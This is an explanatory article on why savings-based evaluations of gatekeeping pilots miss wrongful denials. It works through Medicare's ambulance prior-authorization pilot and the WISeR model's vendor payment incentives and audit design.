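# Can a savings-focused pilot detect the wrongful denials of an automated gatekeeper?

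## What a savings figure shows about denials, and what it leaves out

In insurance and public administration, a gatekeeper is a person, rule or system that decides whether someone gets a service, payment or benefit. Examples include a nurse who reviews requests for back surgery for an insurer, a formula that stops a welfare payment when two databases disagree, and a machine-learning model that sorts claims into those to pay and those to refuse. Governments and insurers now use software for some of these decisions, and they often test it in a pilot first. A pilot is a trial, limited in place, time or scope, that is meant to inform a decision on wider use.

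Gatekeeping in health care often takes the form of prior authorization, a requirement to get the payer's approval before a doctor provides a service. Medicare is the US federal health insurance program for older people and some disabled people. Private insurers run the part called Medicare Advantage, where 99% of enrollees need prior authorization for some services, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). In traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors directly, the requirement has been rare. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees Medicare, began to change that in January 2026 with WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year pilot in six states. Technology companies review the requests under contract, and CMS encourages them to use artificial intelligence.

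Insurers, benefit agencies and city welfare offices also run pilots of their own tools. Some of the pilots that best show how to judge a gatekeeper involved no AI. A clerk with a checklist can wrongly refuse someone just as a model can, and the same methods can catch the mistake.

A gatekeeper makes a wrongful denial when it refuses something the person was entitled to under the rules in force, and a wrongful approval when it grants something the rules did not allow. If a coverage rule is too strict, a refusal that follows it may leave a patient in pain, but it is not a wrongful denial, and no test of the gatekeeper will find the fault in the rule. *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), an evidence guide from AcademyHealth, a US professional body for health policy research, says that any system that screens care in advance will stop some care that patients need, while going without screening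 means paying for some care that they don't need. A better gatekeeper makes fewer errors of both kinds, while one that is merely stricter makes fewer wrongful approvals but more wrongful denials.

### The arithmetic

Payers often judge a pilot by a savings criterion, which measures success by money not spent or money recovered. For a gatekeeper, the simplest version is averted spending, the estimated amount the payer would have paid had it not refused the request. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* uses the term in this sense for claims that reviewers deny before payment. Under the same document, a contractor may earn money for a non-affirmation, Medicare's term for refusing a prior authorization request, but not if the refusal is overturned on resubmission or appeal. So the relevant sum is the cost per case times the number of denials that stand.

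Let *c* be the cost of a case, *D* the number of denials and *W* the number of those denials that were wrongful. Let *a* be the share of wrongly denied people who appeal, and *v* the share of those appeals that succeed. Assume for simplicity that nobody wins an appeal against a correct denial. Then:

savings = *c* × (*D* − *a* × *v* × *W*)

In this expression, wrongful denials are part of *D*, so they raise the savings exactly as correct denials do. Only the fraction that people contest and win, *a* × *v*, is subtracted. When that fraction is small, *W* can grow a lot while the savings barely change.

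Suppose two systems each receive 10,000 requests worth $1,000 apiece and each deny 1,500. System A makes 150 wrongful denials and system B makes 600. For both systems, 10% of wrongful denials are appealed and 80% of those appeals succeed.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Correct denials | 1,350 | 900 |
| Wrongful denials | 150 | 600 |
| Appeals by the wrongly denied | 15 | 60 |
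| Appeals won | 12 | 48 |
| Denials that stand | 1,488 | 1,452 |
| Savings | $1.488 million | $1.452 million |
| Part of the savings that comes from wrongful denials | $138,000 | $552,000 |

The two systems' savings differ by 2.4%, but their wrongful denials differ by a factor of four. In system B, 38% of the money saved was owed to the people who requested it. An official who sees only the savings row would probably call the two systems equivalent, and reasonably so, because the gap would disappear if the average request to system B happened to cost $1,025 instead of $1,000.

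Appeal records are of limited help in telling the two systems apart. The overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that are reversed, is 80% for both. System A has 15 appeals and system B has 60, a difference an attentive official might notice. But if system B sent vaguer refusal letters, so that only 2.5% of its wrongful denials were appealed, it would have 15 appeals, 12 reversals and savings of $1.488 million. Every figure the payer has would then match system A's, even though system B would still make four times as many wrongful denials.

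The chosen rates are close to the published ones. KFF reports that people appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 and won 80.7% of those appeals in whole or part. But those figures cover all denials, and people with a good case may well appeal more often. If half of the wrongly denied appealed, system A would save $1.44 million and system B $1.26 million, a gap of 12.5%. The payer could notice a gap that large but would still not know whether system B was making mistakes or its region was sending in fewer requests that break the rules.

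Holding the number of denials fixed also makes the savings criterion look better than it is, because in practice a gatekeeper can add denials. At the rates in the table, each additional correct denial adds $1,000 to the savings and each additional wrongful one adds $920 on average. A third system with all of A's 1,350 correct denials and 600 wrongful ones would save $1.902 million, 28% more than A, and would rank first in any comparison based on savings.

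### Why wrongful denials stay out of sight

Few people appeal a denial, because appealing takes time, paperwork and the knowledge that one can appeal at all. AcademyHealth points out that a denial also tends to arrive when the patient is least able to fight it. In the example, appeals show that at least 12 of system A's 1,500 denials were wrong, but they give no information about the 1,485 that nobody appealed. AcademyHealth warns against applying the 80% overturn rate to all denials, because the people who appeal tend to have stronger cases. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first reviewer erred. KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked the documents needed to justify the service, which the appeal then supplied. Appealed denials are therefore a small and unrepresentative sample, and a payer cannot tell from appeals alone whether the sample overstates or understates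 the share of wrongful denials, or by how much.

A second difficulty remains even for a payer that wants to check every case. If the payer approves a scan, the scan finds a tumor or doesn't, but if the payer refuses it, usually nobody learns what it would have found. Machine learning researchers call the recorded result of a case its label. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the situation in which labels exist only for the cases that a decision-maker let through. In the paper's bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Because the judge chooses whom to release, the released defendants are not a random sample, and a prediction model that looks accurate on them may be much less accurate on everyone else.

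D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem as a graduate student consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. Human loan officers had made the past decisions, and the company had repayment data only for the loans they granted. It could easily check the model's predictions of default on those loans, but when the model would have approved an applicant whom an officer had turned away, there was no repayment record to check.

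D'Amour writes *D* = 1 for a denial, *D* = 0 for an approval, and *Y*(0) for what would happen if the lender granted the loan, with 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The lender can measure how often *D* = 0 and *Y*(0) = 1 occur together, because those are its bad loans, but not how often *D* = 1 and *Y*(0) = 0 do, because those are good borrowers it turned away. D'Amour adds that the observable error reduces the lender's profits, while the unobservable one harms the applicant. A payer with a gatekeeping pilot is in the lender's position. An auditor can examine the paid claims from its wrongful approvals, but its wrongful denials appear as savings.

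*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that the problem arises wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out, citing research on credit scoring. In that research, tests of lending algorithms on approved applicants systematically misstated how accurate and fair the algorithms were for everyone who applied. A vendor that tests its denial software only on requests a payer once approved runs the same risk.

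What is missing, though, depends on the question. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between labels that exist for every individual but are hidden and labels that come into existence only on acceptance. Gatekeeping has both. Whether a patient met the coverage rules was already settled on the day of the refusal, and a second reviewer with the same file and enough time to read it can often work out the answer. The file can't show whether the treatment would have helped, because the treatment never took place. A payer needs only the hidden kind of label to count wrongful denials, as defined above, but needs other evidence to learn how the denials affected people's health.

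Both difficulties concern people who asked and were turned down, but some never ask. AcademyHealth describes three ways prior authorization reduces the use of a service: the plan denies the request, the doctor and patient switch to a covered alternative, or the doctor never submits a request because a denial seems likely or the practice can't absorb the paperwork. AcademyHealth judges the third to be the largest, and it leaves no denial or appeal to review. Strictly speaking, this is not a wrongful denial, but a patient entitled to the service still goes without it, and an auditor who reopened every denial in the pilot would not find that patient.

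The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* summarizes a study that used electronic health records to compare the six WISeR pilot states with the rest of the country. Over the first six months, epidural steroid injections for back pain fell 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted services fell about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no decline, so the new requirement likely caused the drop. The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to about 9% in the second. Michael Barnett, a physician and co-author, suggests in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) that doctors may be adapting quickly.

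These are counts of services delivered, so they can't separate refused requests from requests that nobody made. The lead author, Hannah Neprash, says that the team cannot yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Any savings figure built from such a comparison has the same limitation. It is more complete than averted spending because it includes people who were deterred from asking, but it counts all the care they went without as savings. AcademyHealth makes this point about drug coverage, where about half of the patients whom a restriction steered away from one drug ended up taking none at all. Nobody has measured whether those patients avoided unnecessary treatment or lost treatment they needed.

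### Why payers use savings anyway

Payers still have good reason to cut wasteful spending and count the savings. Budgets are limited, and money that goes to requests outside the rules has to come from taxpayers, premiums or other patients' care. When CMS invited companies to take part in WISeR, it put wasteful spending at an estimated 25% of all health spending. According to AcademyHealth, traditional Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, a bandage-like product for wounds, rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. Medicare Advantage plans, which restricted the products through review, spent about 93% less on clinically similar patients.

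Wrongful approvals can also hurt the people who receive them. An unnecessary injection or implant carries the risks of the procedure without the benefit. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute, says Medicare's pilot could steer patients away from unneeded treatment but could also delay care they need. Loosening prior authorization also costs money. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a bill Congress considered in 2022 to reform prior authorization in Medicare Advantage would cost roughly $16 billion over ten years, and AcademyHealth observes that advocates of reform rarely say who should pay.

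There is also a practical reason. A payer can work out savings from its own records within months, whereas harm to patients takes longer to appear and shows up in other people's records. According to AcademyHealth's summary of the field, researchers have measured the savings much better than the burdens. The payer collects the savings, while the staff time, delays and forgone care fall on doctors and patients, so a payer can report its own accounts honestly and still leave out most of the burdens.

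Yet even a payer whose only aim is to stop improper spending has reason to count wrongful denials. Correct denials save $1.35 million under system A and $900,000 under system B. If both systems received the same requests, then B also approved 450 improper ones that A caught. The savings total shows neither these wrongful approvals nor B's wrongful denials, because the savings from the wrongful denials offset the money lost to the wrongful approvals. Besides tracking savings in WISeR, CMS requires a clinician to review every non-affirmation, audits its contractors' decisions and can cut their pay for inaccuracy. How well such checks work depends on which cases the auditors open.

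Counterfactual review and outcome tracking can supply information that a savings figure leaves out. In a counterfactual review, independent reviewers decide a sample of cases again, without deferring to the first answer, to learn what the right decision was. If the sample is random, it covers people who never appealed as well as those who did. Outcome tracking records whether people, including those the gatekeeper refused, later got the service, paid for it themselves, fell ill or fell into debt. It cannot show what the refused treatment would have done for any one person.

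To measure that, and any effect on people who never applied, a payer needs a comparison group. A randomized rollout creates one by using a lottery to choose which people, offices or areas get the new system first. If the evaluators then follow everyone in both groups, whether or not they made a request, they can attribute to the gatekeeper any difference in health or hardship larger than chance would produce.

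## Medicare's ambulance pilot, expanded after checks on savings and outcomes

Medicare has already expanded one prior authorization pilot nationwide, after comparing savings and health outcomes with those in states outside the pilot. It covered repetitive, scheduled, non-emergency ambulance rides, mostly to dialysis. The pilot used no AI, and its reviewers were people, many of them nurses. In its Federal Register notice announcing WISeR (2025), CMS cites the ambulance pilot as evidence that prior authorization need not harm patients.

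### From three states to the whole country

Medicare pays for a non-emergency ambulance ride only if the patient's condition rules out other ways of traveling. A dialysis patient who can safely sit in a wheelchair van generally does not qualify, even if no van is available. For years Medicare paid for many rides that broke this rule. In focus groups, ambulance companies and dialysis staff described recruiters hanging around clinics to sign up patients who plainly didn't need an ambulance.

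CMS began the pilot in December 2014 in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina, which it chose for their high use of these rides and high rates of improper payment. Congress added Delaware, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia, West Virginia and the District of Columbia starting in January 2016.

Under the pilot, an ambulance company sends the patient's records to the regional contractor that handles Medicare claims. A company can skip this step, but the contractor then reviews every claim before paying it, starting with the fourth round trip in 30 days. An approval covers up to 40 round trips in 60 days. If the contractor does not approve the request, the company or the patient can resubmit it as often as they like, or the company can provide the ride, receive a claim denial and appeal. CMS kept the same coverage rules and document requirements but had contractors check the documents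 earlier.

CMS announced the national expansion in September 2020 but delayed it in the new states because of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to CMS's *Prior Authorization of Repetitive, Scheduled Non-Emergent Ambulance Transport*, the remaining states and territories joined in five waves between December 1, 2021 and August 1, 2022. The program was still running in January 2026.

### The legal test for expansion

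CMS ran the pilot under section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services test new ways of paying for and delivering care. Subsection (c), quoted in CMS's *CMMI Model Certifications*, sets the conditions for expanding such a test:

- The Secretary must expect the expansion either to reduce spending without reducing the quality of care, or to improve quality without increasing spending.
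- The Chief Actuary of CMS, the agency's senior forecaster of costs, must certify that the expansion would not increase net program spending.
- The Secretary must determine that the expansion would not deny or limit the coverage or provision of benefits.

The Secretary can normally choose whether to expand a pilot that meets these conditions, but Congress required expansion of the ambulance pilot if it met them. CMS lists certifications for only four pilots.

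*Medicare Program; National Expansion of the Prior Authorization Model for Repetitive, Scheduled* (2020), the expansion notice in the Federal Register, reports that the Chief Actuary certified the pilot on March 28, 2018, finding that the savings would far exceed the cost of running the reviews even on the most conservative assumptions. The Secretary made the other two findings on May 29, 2019. In support, CMS cited interim evaluations by Mathematica, a research company it had hired. The more recent one found that rides fell 63% and spending on them fell 72%, with no overall effect on quality.

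The actuary's certificate covers only spending, so wrongful denials can raise the savings it certifies. The quality condition could detect these denials if they make enough people ill. The condition on benefits is the most relevant, because a gatekeeper that often refuses eligible people limits the provision of benefits even if the coverage rules stay the same. But the law does not require anyone to reassess a sample of denials, and the notice gives the Secretary's finding on benefits without the evidence for it.

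### What the evaluation measured

Mathematica published its final report, *Evaluation of the Medicare Prior Authorization Model for Repetitive Scheduled Non-Emergent Ambulance* (Asher, Contreary and colleagues, 2021), in May 2021, eight months after CMS announced the expansion. The evaluators used Medicare claims from 2012 to 2019 to follow people with kidney failure, severe pressure ulcers (deep bedsores) or both, because more than 85% of the people who used these rides had one of the conditions. The sample contained about 604,000 people in the pilot states and 1.13 million in 13 comparison states, which they matched on earlier ride use, ambulance supply and rural population.

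They then used difference-in-differences. They measured how much an outcome changed in the pilot states after the start date and subtracted the change in the comparison states over the same period. The remainder is the pilot's effect if outcomes in the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, as they had before the pilot. Asher and colleagues say the main limitation of this analysis is the lack of random assignment. CMS had picked the original three states because they were unusual, which made good matches hard to find.

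A great strength of the design is that it sampled people by diagnosis, whether or not anyone had requested a ride for them. The results therefore include people whose ambulance company never sent in a request, and there may have been many. In the original three states, 45% of the companies that provided these rides stopped billing Medicare within a year of the start, and nearly two-thirds of those stopped before the reviews began.

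During the pilot, up to 2019, rides and spending on them both fell by 72%. Medicare saved about $746 million on rides and about $1 billion in total for the people in the sample. The table shows the chance of each event per person per quarter, with changes in percentage points.

| Outcome | Before the pilot | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency ambulance trip | 18.8% | 0.0 |
| Emergency department visit | 35.9% | −0.9 |
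| Unplanned hospital admission | 26.3% | −1.0 |
| Death | 5.5% | 0.0 |
| Scheduled dialysis (kidney failure only) | 54.3% | −0.8 |
| Emergency dialysis (kidney failure only) | 2.3% | +0.5 |
| Admission for kidney failure complications (kidney failure only) | 1.9% | −0.3 |

Asher and colleagues conclude that the pilot had few or no adverse effects on care. Most of the table supports this conclusion, and the fall in admissions for complications is reassuring because missed dialysis would likely increase them.

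The dialysis results are less reassuring, with emergency dialysis up by about a fifth and scheduled dialysis down slightly. Both changes are statistically significant. The evaluators call them small, which is true as a share of everyone with kidney failure, but few of those people had been using the rides. The savings figures imply about 2.65 million person-quarters (one person followed for three months) in the pilot states after the start, some 1.9 million of them for people with kidney failure. The rise therefore amounts to roughly 9,000 additional person-quarters with emergency dialysis. CMS's summary of the second interim evaluation had reported no effect on access to dialysis.

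The evaluation team found similar evidence between 2016 and early 2017, when it interviewed 46 patients and caregivers, ran online focus groups with 154 ambulance staff, clinic staff and doctors, and collected 529 survey responses. In the six jurisdictions that joined in 2016, 64% of survey respondents said patients had delayed or canceled treatment because of a non-affirmation. Some patients learned of the refusal just before an appointment and had to cancel it or find a lift at short notice. Others drove themselves in hazardous conditions or paid for transport they could barely afford.

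These accounts can't establish how common the problem was, because ambulance companies had lost income, few people answered the survey, and the team finished its fieldwork about three years before the claims data ended. But clinic staff reported missed sessions, and the claims, a separate source, show more emergency dialysis. Asher and colleagues note that the two findings are consistent.

### How much harm the evaluation could have missed

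The pilot lowered the share of the sample using the rides in a given quarter by about 3 percentage points. Any harm from losing a ride would therefore affect about 3 people in every 100, but the evaluators measured outcomes for all 100.

A rough calculation from the published sample sizes suggests that the evaluators had at least an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the quarterly death rate only if the rise was about 0.07 percentage points or more. A rise of that size would have added about 1,900 deaths over the pilot to the roughly 146,000 that would have occurred anyway. The true threshold is probably higher, because the calculation treats every person-quarter as independent and ignores the weighting of the comparison group.

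If a tenth of the people who lost rides had been entitled to them, they would account for about 8,000 person-quarters. To produce 1,900 deaths, their risk of dying would have to rise by about 24 percentage points per quarter, when the usual risk in the sample was 5.5%. The evaluation is good evidence against a catastrophe among everyone who lost rides, but it provides little evidence on whether a wrongly refused minority suffered serious but less extreme harm.

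Hospital admissions should be a more sensitive measure than deaths, because they are more common and respond sooner. The evaluators found that admissions fell by 1 percentage point, but they had no reason to think that losing ambulance rides keeps people out of hospital. They attributed the fall to chance or to underlying differences between the two groups of states. Chance is the weaker explanation, since it would produce a fall that large less than once in a thousand times. The evaluators also mention a change in how Medicare paid long-term care hospitals, which affected some comparison states much more than others.

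If something unrelated to the pilot pushed the estimate down by a point, it could have hidden a smaller rise caused by the pilot. In the example above, patients wrongly refused make up 0.3% of the sample. If all of them had been hospitalized as a result, admissions would have risen by 0.3 points, and the evaluators would have reported a fall of 0.7 points instead of 1.0. A bigger sample would not fix this, because the error comes from the choice of states.

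The chance of an emergency ambulance trip fell by 0.7 points in the original three pilot states and rose by 0.5 points in the six jurisdictions added later. Both estimates are statistically significant, but they average to about zero. Asher and colleagues expect a national program to resemble the later group, whose ride use was closer to the national average before the pilot. Scheduled dialysis also fell the most in that group, by 1.5 points.

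### Whether anyone checked the refusals

The evaluators did not re-examine individual refusals. In the survey, most ambulance companies and clinics agreed that some patients who needed an ambulance were now being refused one. Many also complained that the contractors applied the rules too rigidly. Asher and colleagues report these complaints but state that they did not evaluate their validity.

In one complaint, an ambulance company described taking a man who had lost several limbs to dialysis and wound care at least three times a week. The contractor approved his rides from January to mid-June, then refused them because his records did not address his inability to walk or transfer. The company said it had sent the same documents as before. The man had died the week before the notice arrived. A second reviewer with both files could have established whether the refusal or the earlier approvals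 broke the rules, or whether the company's account was wrong.

Medicare re-examines a random sample of claims to estimate improper payments, and according to the expansion notice, the sample may include rides approved in advance. It cannot include refused requests that never become claims.

Ambulance companies told the evaluators that contractors approved on average 36% of requests at the first attempt in the original three states and 45% in the later group. Contractors approved another 31% and 28%, respectively, after at least one resubmission. These figures are the recollections of 131 companies from the pilot's early period, and approval rates rose later. They are partial evidence that many first refusals concerned patients who turned out to qualify once the paperwork was complete.

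Whether such a refusal is wrongful depends on whether it is judged by the medical rule or the documentation rule, because the patient met the medical condition but the file did not prove it. The missing proof had to come from a doctor, who got paid whether or not Medicare approved the ride and who, as one contractor's reviewer put it, had "no skin in the game." A second reviewer working only from the original file would uphold the refusal, so to find these cases the reviewer would have to contact the doctor or examine the patient.

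The size of the drop in rides is a reason to look for wrongful denials. In the press release announcing the expansion, CMS (2020) estimated that 22.6% of payments for non-emergency ambulance rides were improper in 2017 and 18.6% in 2018. But in the six later jurisdictions, where ride use had been near the national average, the pilot cut the use of repetitive rides by 58%. One explanation is that repetitive rides broke the rules far more often than other non-emergency rides, which is plausible given what auditors had found about dialysis transport. Another is that the pilot also stopped a substantial number of rides that Medicare should have covered. The two figures describe different sets of rides, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

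Asher and colleagues came closest to an answer by studying people who received nursing or other care at home. These people were likely to be entitled to ambulance rides, since Medicare usually pays for home care only if the patient is homebound. If reviewers were sorting requests accurately, this group should have kept more of its rides, but its ride use fell much as everyone else's did. An earlier analysis of people who had received a hospital bed gave similar results. The evaluators suggest that home care may be a poor proxy for needing an ambulance, and they may be right, because many homebound people can sit in a car. But the same result would appear if the pilot had cut off eligible and ineligible patients alike.

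The pilot did spare the sickest group to some extent. Ride use fell by almost half among people with both kidney failure and severe pressure ulcers, who are the most likely to need a stretcher, and by more than three-quarters among people with kidney failure alone. Nobody established how many of the sicker group's lost rides Medicare should have paid for.

### When total spending reveals a wrongful denial

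The evaluators also tracked total cost of care, which is everything Medicare spent on a person, not only on the service under review. This can indirectly reveal wrongful denials. Suppose a contractor wrongly refuses rides to a dialysis patient, who misses sessions and is hospitalized two weeks later with fluid on the lungs. Medicare saves the price of the rides but pays the hospital bill. If this happens often, total spending falls by less than spending on rides does, or even rises.

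In the pilot, total spending fell by $381 per person per quarter, more than the $281 that Medicare saved on the repetitive rides. Spending on all ambulance services fell by $352, so spending on other care changed little on balance. The evaluation rules out the possibility that everyone who lost rides in a quarter needed a hospital stay costing, say, $15,000, because those stays would have added about $450 per person in the sample and wiped out the savings.

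If one in ten had needed such a stay, the added cost would have been $45 per person, too little for the evaluators to recognize against average spending of about $16,000 a quarter. Among people with pressure ulcers alone, the pilot saved $13 per person on rides, but total spending rose by $236. Asher and colleagues suspect outside causes, such as the change in payments to long-term care hospitals. If they are right, events unrelated to the pilot can shift total spending by several times the cost of a fairly common harm.

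A wrongful denial raises total cost of care only if the patient gets treatment for the resulting harm, the payer under study covers that treatment, and the bill arrives before the data end. Much of what patients described in the interviews fails at least one of these conditions. If a daughter hurts her father while lifting him into a car and he does not seek treatment, Medicare pays nothing. Medicare also does not pay for his taxi or wheelchair van, and no claim records his anxiety about how he will get to his next dialysis session. If he skips that session, Medicare saves the cost of the dialysis as well as the ride.

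A wrongful denial that leads to death can lower Medicare's spending instead of raising it. A patient who dies in intensive care may run up a large final bill, but one who dies at home after missing treatment may leave none. Medicare then stops paying for that person's care, which at the sample's average removes about $64,000 a year from its spending. The evaluators averaged spending over people still alive, so the missing years do not count as zeros, but the average still falls when those who die would have cost more than average. A payer that relied on total cost alone could record such a death as a further saving, so the evaluators' separate count of deaths was necessary despite its limited sensitivity.

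## Medicare's WISeR pilot, where vendors are paid from averted spending

In WISeR, CMS pays technology companies a share of the money that Medicare does not spend because of their refusals, whereas it paid the contractors in the ambulance pilot for the cost of their reviews. WISeR began on January 1, 2026, with one vendor in each of six states: Zyter in Arizona, Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Cohere Health in Texas and Virtix Health in Washington. CMS plans to run it through 2031.

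CMS justified the pilot on patient safety as well as savings. In its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), the agency argued that unnecessary procedures, particularly invasive ones, can cause patients avoidable harm. It cited an estimate that treatment by providers whom the government later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths among Medicare patients. That figure covers everything those providers did, so it supports policing fraud more than screening every request for a back injection.

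Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS center in charge of the pilot, told KFF Health News (*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, 2026) that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud and abuse. If so, most requests come from honest doctors, and even a low error rate can produce many wrongful denials. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 requests break the rules, a reviewer who catches all 100 but also refuses 5% of the 900 proper ones makes 45 wrongful denials, almost a third of all refusals.

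### How a request moves through the pilot

The list of services CMS gave applicants included epidural steroid injections for back pain, surgery for spinal fractures, implanted nerve stimulators, fusion of neck vertebrae, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and, in some states, skin substitutes for wounds. CMS dropped a few services before the launch and started with 13. It looked for elective treatments that doctors do not usually try first and that cost more than the review, and it tried to leave out any where a delay could endanger the patient.

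Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first and let the vendor review the bill. A vendor should answer an advance request within three days, or two if waiting could seriously endanger the patient's life or health. Software may approve a request without human help, but before the vendor refuses one, a clinician must review the file and confirm that the request fails Medicare's coverage rules. The pilot does not change those rules.

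After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times, as in the ambulance pilot, and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition. But nobody can appeal the refusal itself, only the claim denial that follows if the doctor provides the service anyway. Before providing it, the doctor must warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay. A patient who can't risk the bill for an implant therefore can't appeal in practice, and WISeR's overturn rate will cover only patients who went ahead with treatment.

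If a doctor treats first, the claims contractor suspends payment and the vendor asks for the medical records. If the records don't arrive within 45 days, the contractor denies the claim.

Since July 2026, vendors have been able to exempt doctors who make at least 10 requests in an assessment period and win approval for at least 90% of them. Vendors may lower the 90% threshold but not raise it. An exemption lasts at least a year, during which the vendor may ask for records on no more than 10 claims. The exemption should spare careful doctors the paperwork, but only if the vendor is accurate. If 95% of a doctor's requests are proper, and the vendor refuses all the improper ones and a tenth of the proper ones, the doctor's approval rate is 85.5%, which is too low to qualify under a 90% threshold. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review call 90% a high bar given current denial patterns.

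### The payment formula

For each refusal that qualifies, CMS pays the vendor:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare paid in that state over the previous 12 months for an approved visit or operation involving the service. The discount is the share of claims for the service that contractors in the state denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, before the pilot. CMS subtracts it because contractors would have saved some of the money anyway. The quality multiplier depends on how many of the available quality points a vendor earns.

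For a service with a $4,000 benchmark and a 3% discount, the amount before the quality adjustment is $4,000 × 0.97 × 0.25, or $970.

| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment per refusal | Refusals needed to earn $970,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% or more | 100% | $970.00 | 1,000 |
| 60% to 84% | 95% | $921.50 | 1,053 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $873.00 | 1,112 |

A vendor in the bottom band can earn as much as one in the top band by making 11.1% more refusals that it is paid for. If carelessness causes both the low score and the extra refusals, the vendor may lose no pay by being careless, provided that CMS relies on the multiplier alone.

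CMS pays the vendor for a refusal only if no resubmission succeeds within 120 days and no appeal has led Medicare to pay for the service. It pays only once for the same patient, doctor and service in that period, however many times the vendor refuses. If a doctor wins approval with a request sent on day 121, CMS treats the request as new and the vendor keeps its payment for the original refusal.

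Vendors may also refuse a request for technical errors or insufficient documents. The payment conditions in CMS's guide do not exclude these refusals, as long as the request included a few basic items such as the patient's Medicare number. The ambulance pilot showed that many first refusals of this kind can involve patients who qualify once someone completes the file.

In its CMS payment summary, the agency argues that the design encourages accurate first decisions, because the vendor bears the cost of every resubmission and receives only one payment. The strength of this incentive depends on the price of the service. Suppose a vendor refuses a proper request for the $4,000 service, and let *p* be the chance that the doctor resubmits and wins. The vendor earns $970 if the refusal stands. If it doesn't, the vendor earns nothing and spends, say, $200 on the second review and a specialist's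 time. The expected gain is:

970 × (1 − *p*) − 200 × *p* = 970 − 1,170 × *p*

The vendor profits from the wrongful refusal unless *p* exceeds 83%. For a $400 service, the payment is $97 and the refusal loses money once *p* passes 33%. So CMS's argument holds fairly well for cheap services, but for expensive implants it requires more than four in five wrongly refused doctors to contest the refusal and win. The calculation leaves out the clinician's time on the first refusal, the risk of an audit and the professional standards of the clinicians who review the files, all of which encourage accurate decisions.

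The savings calculated by the formula can also differ from Medicare's actual savings. If a patient who is denied an injection has surgery instead, Medicare pays for the surgery and still pays the vendor a quarter of the injection's discounted price. CMS says in its request for applications that it does not hold vendors accountable for the total cost of care. Dorota Gribbin, a New Jersey rehabilitation physician, told KFF Health News that one of her patients had gone to the hospital for more expensive care before the authorization for a back procedure came through.

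The discount is probably too small as well. Suppose contractors used to deny 3% of all claims for a service and a vendor now refuses 30% of requests, including those the contractors would have denied. For every 100 requests, the vendor then averts the cost of at most 27 services, because contractors would have denied 3 of the 30 anyway. CMS deducts only 3% of the 30, so it credits the vendor with averting the cost of 29.1.

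### The checks on vendors

CMS can take back a vendor's payment if a doctor later wins an appeal. Its audit results and timeliness both count toward the quality score. If a vendor performs badly, CMS can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or end the vendor's participation.

These powers matter more than the multiplier, which can't cut pay by more than 10%. A vendor that expects CMS to withhold a whole quarter's payment has a strong reason to be careful. The threat of termination is less credible because each state has only one vendor, so CMS would have to find a replacement or suspend the reviews there.

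The audits could make a careless vendor look accurate if they sample approvals and refusals together. System B from the earlier example refused 1,500 of 10,000 requests, 600 of them wrongly. An auditor would find wrongful denials in about 6% of a random sample of all its decisions, but in about 40% of a random sample of its refusals. CMS describes its audit process in a separate Data Reporting Guide, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. Neither the request for applications nor the participant guide commits the agency to a random sample of refusals.

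Under its wider quality plan, CMS will measure the review process, including accuracy, speed, resubmissions and appeals. It will also survey doctors and patients about how easy the process was and how clearly the vendor explained its decisions, and it will monitor health outcomes.

CMS says that assessing quality for each item or service "is infeasible" because the services are so varied and some have no validated quality measure. Instead, it may track outcomes such as unplanned hospital admissions, emergency visits, adverse events and deaths. It also mentions looking for signs that the original problem persists, such as more surgery or new prescriptions for pain medication after pain treatment is refused.

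The agency's reasoning has some merit, because a single health measure can't cover both incontinence devices and neck surgery, and developing 13 good ones would take years. But wrongful denials can be counted without measuring health, by checking patients' files against coverage rules, and CMS chose these services partly because they already had published rules. A pain score would also be feasible for the injections, the most common service in the pilot. The survey topics that CMS lists concern the paperwork, so patients could report whether the vendor refused promptly and clearly, but not whether they could still walk.

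### Early effects on the use of services

Neprash and Barnett's study, published in *JAMA* in October 2026, found falls of about 15% in epidural steroid injections and 20% in the other targeted services. According to the University of Minnesota, they used Epic Cosmos, a database of health records from more than 300 million patients, to count how often traditional Medicare patients received the services each month, from two years before the pilot's launch to six months after it. Brown University School of Public Health counts 41 service types, because each of the 13 categories can contain several procedures.

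Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, reproduces the raw changes from the paper. The last column of this table combines them into a relative change.

| Services | Pilot states | Other states | Pilot states relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% | −18% |
| Other targeted services | −22% | −4% | −19% |
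| Services CMS planned to include but left out | −2% | +5% | −7% |

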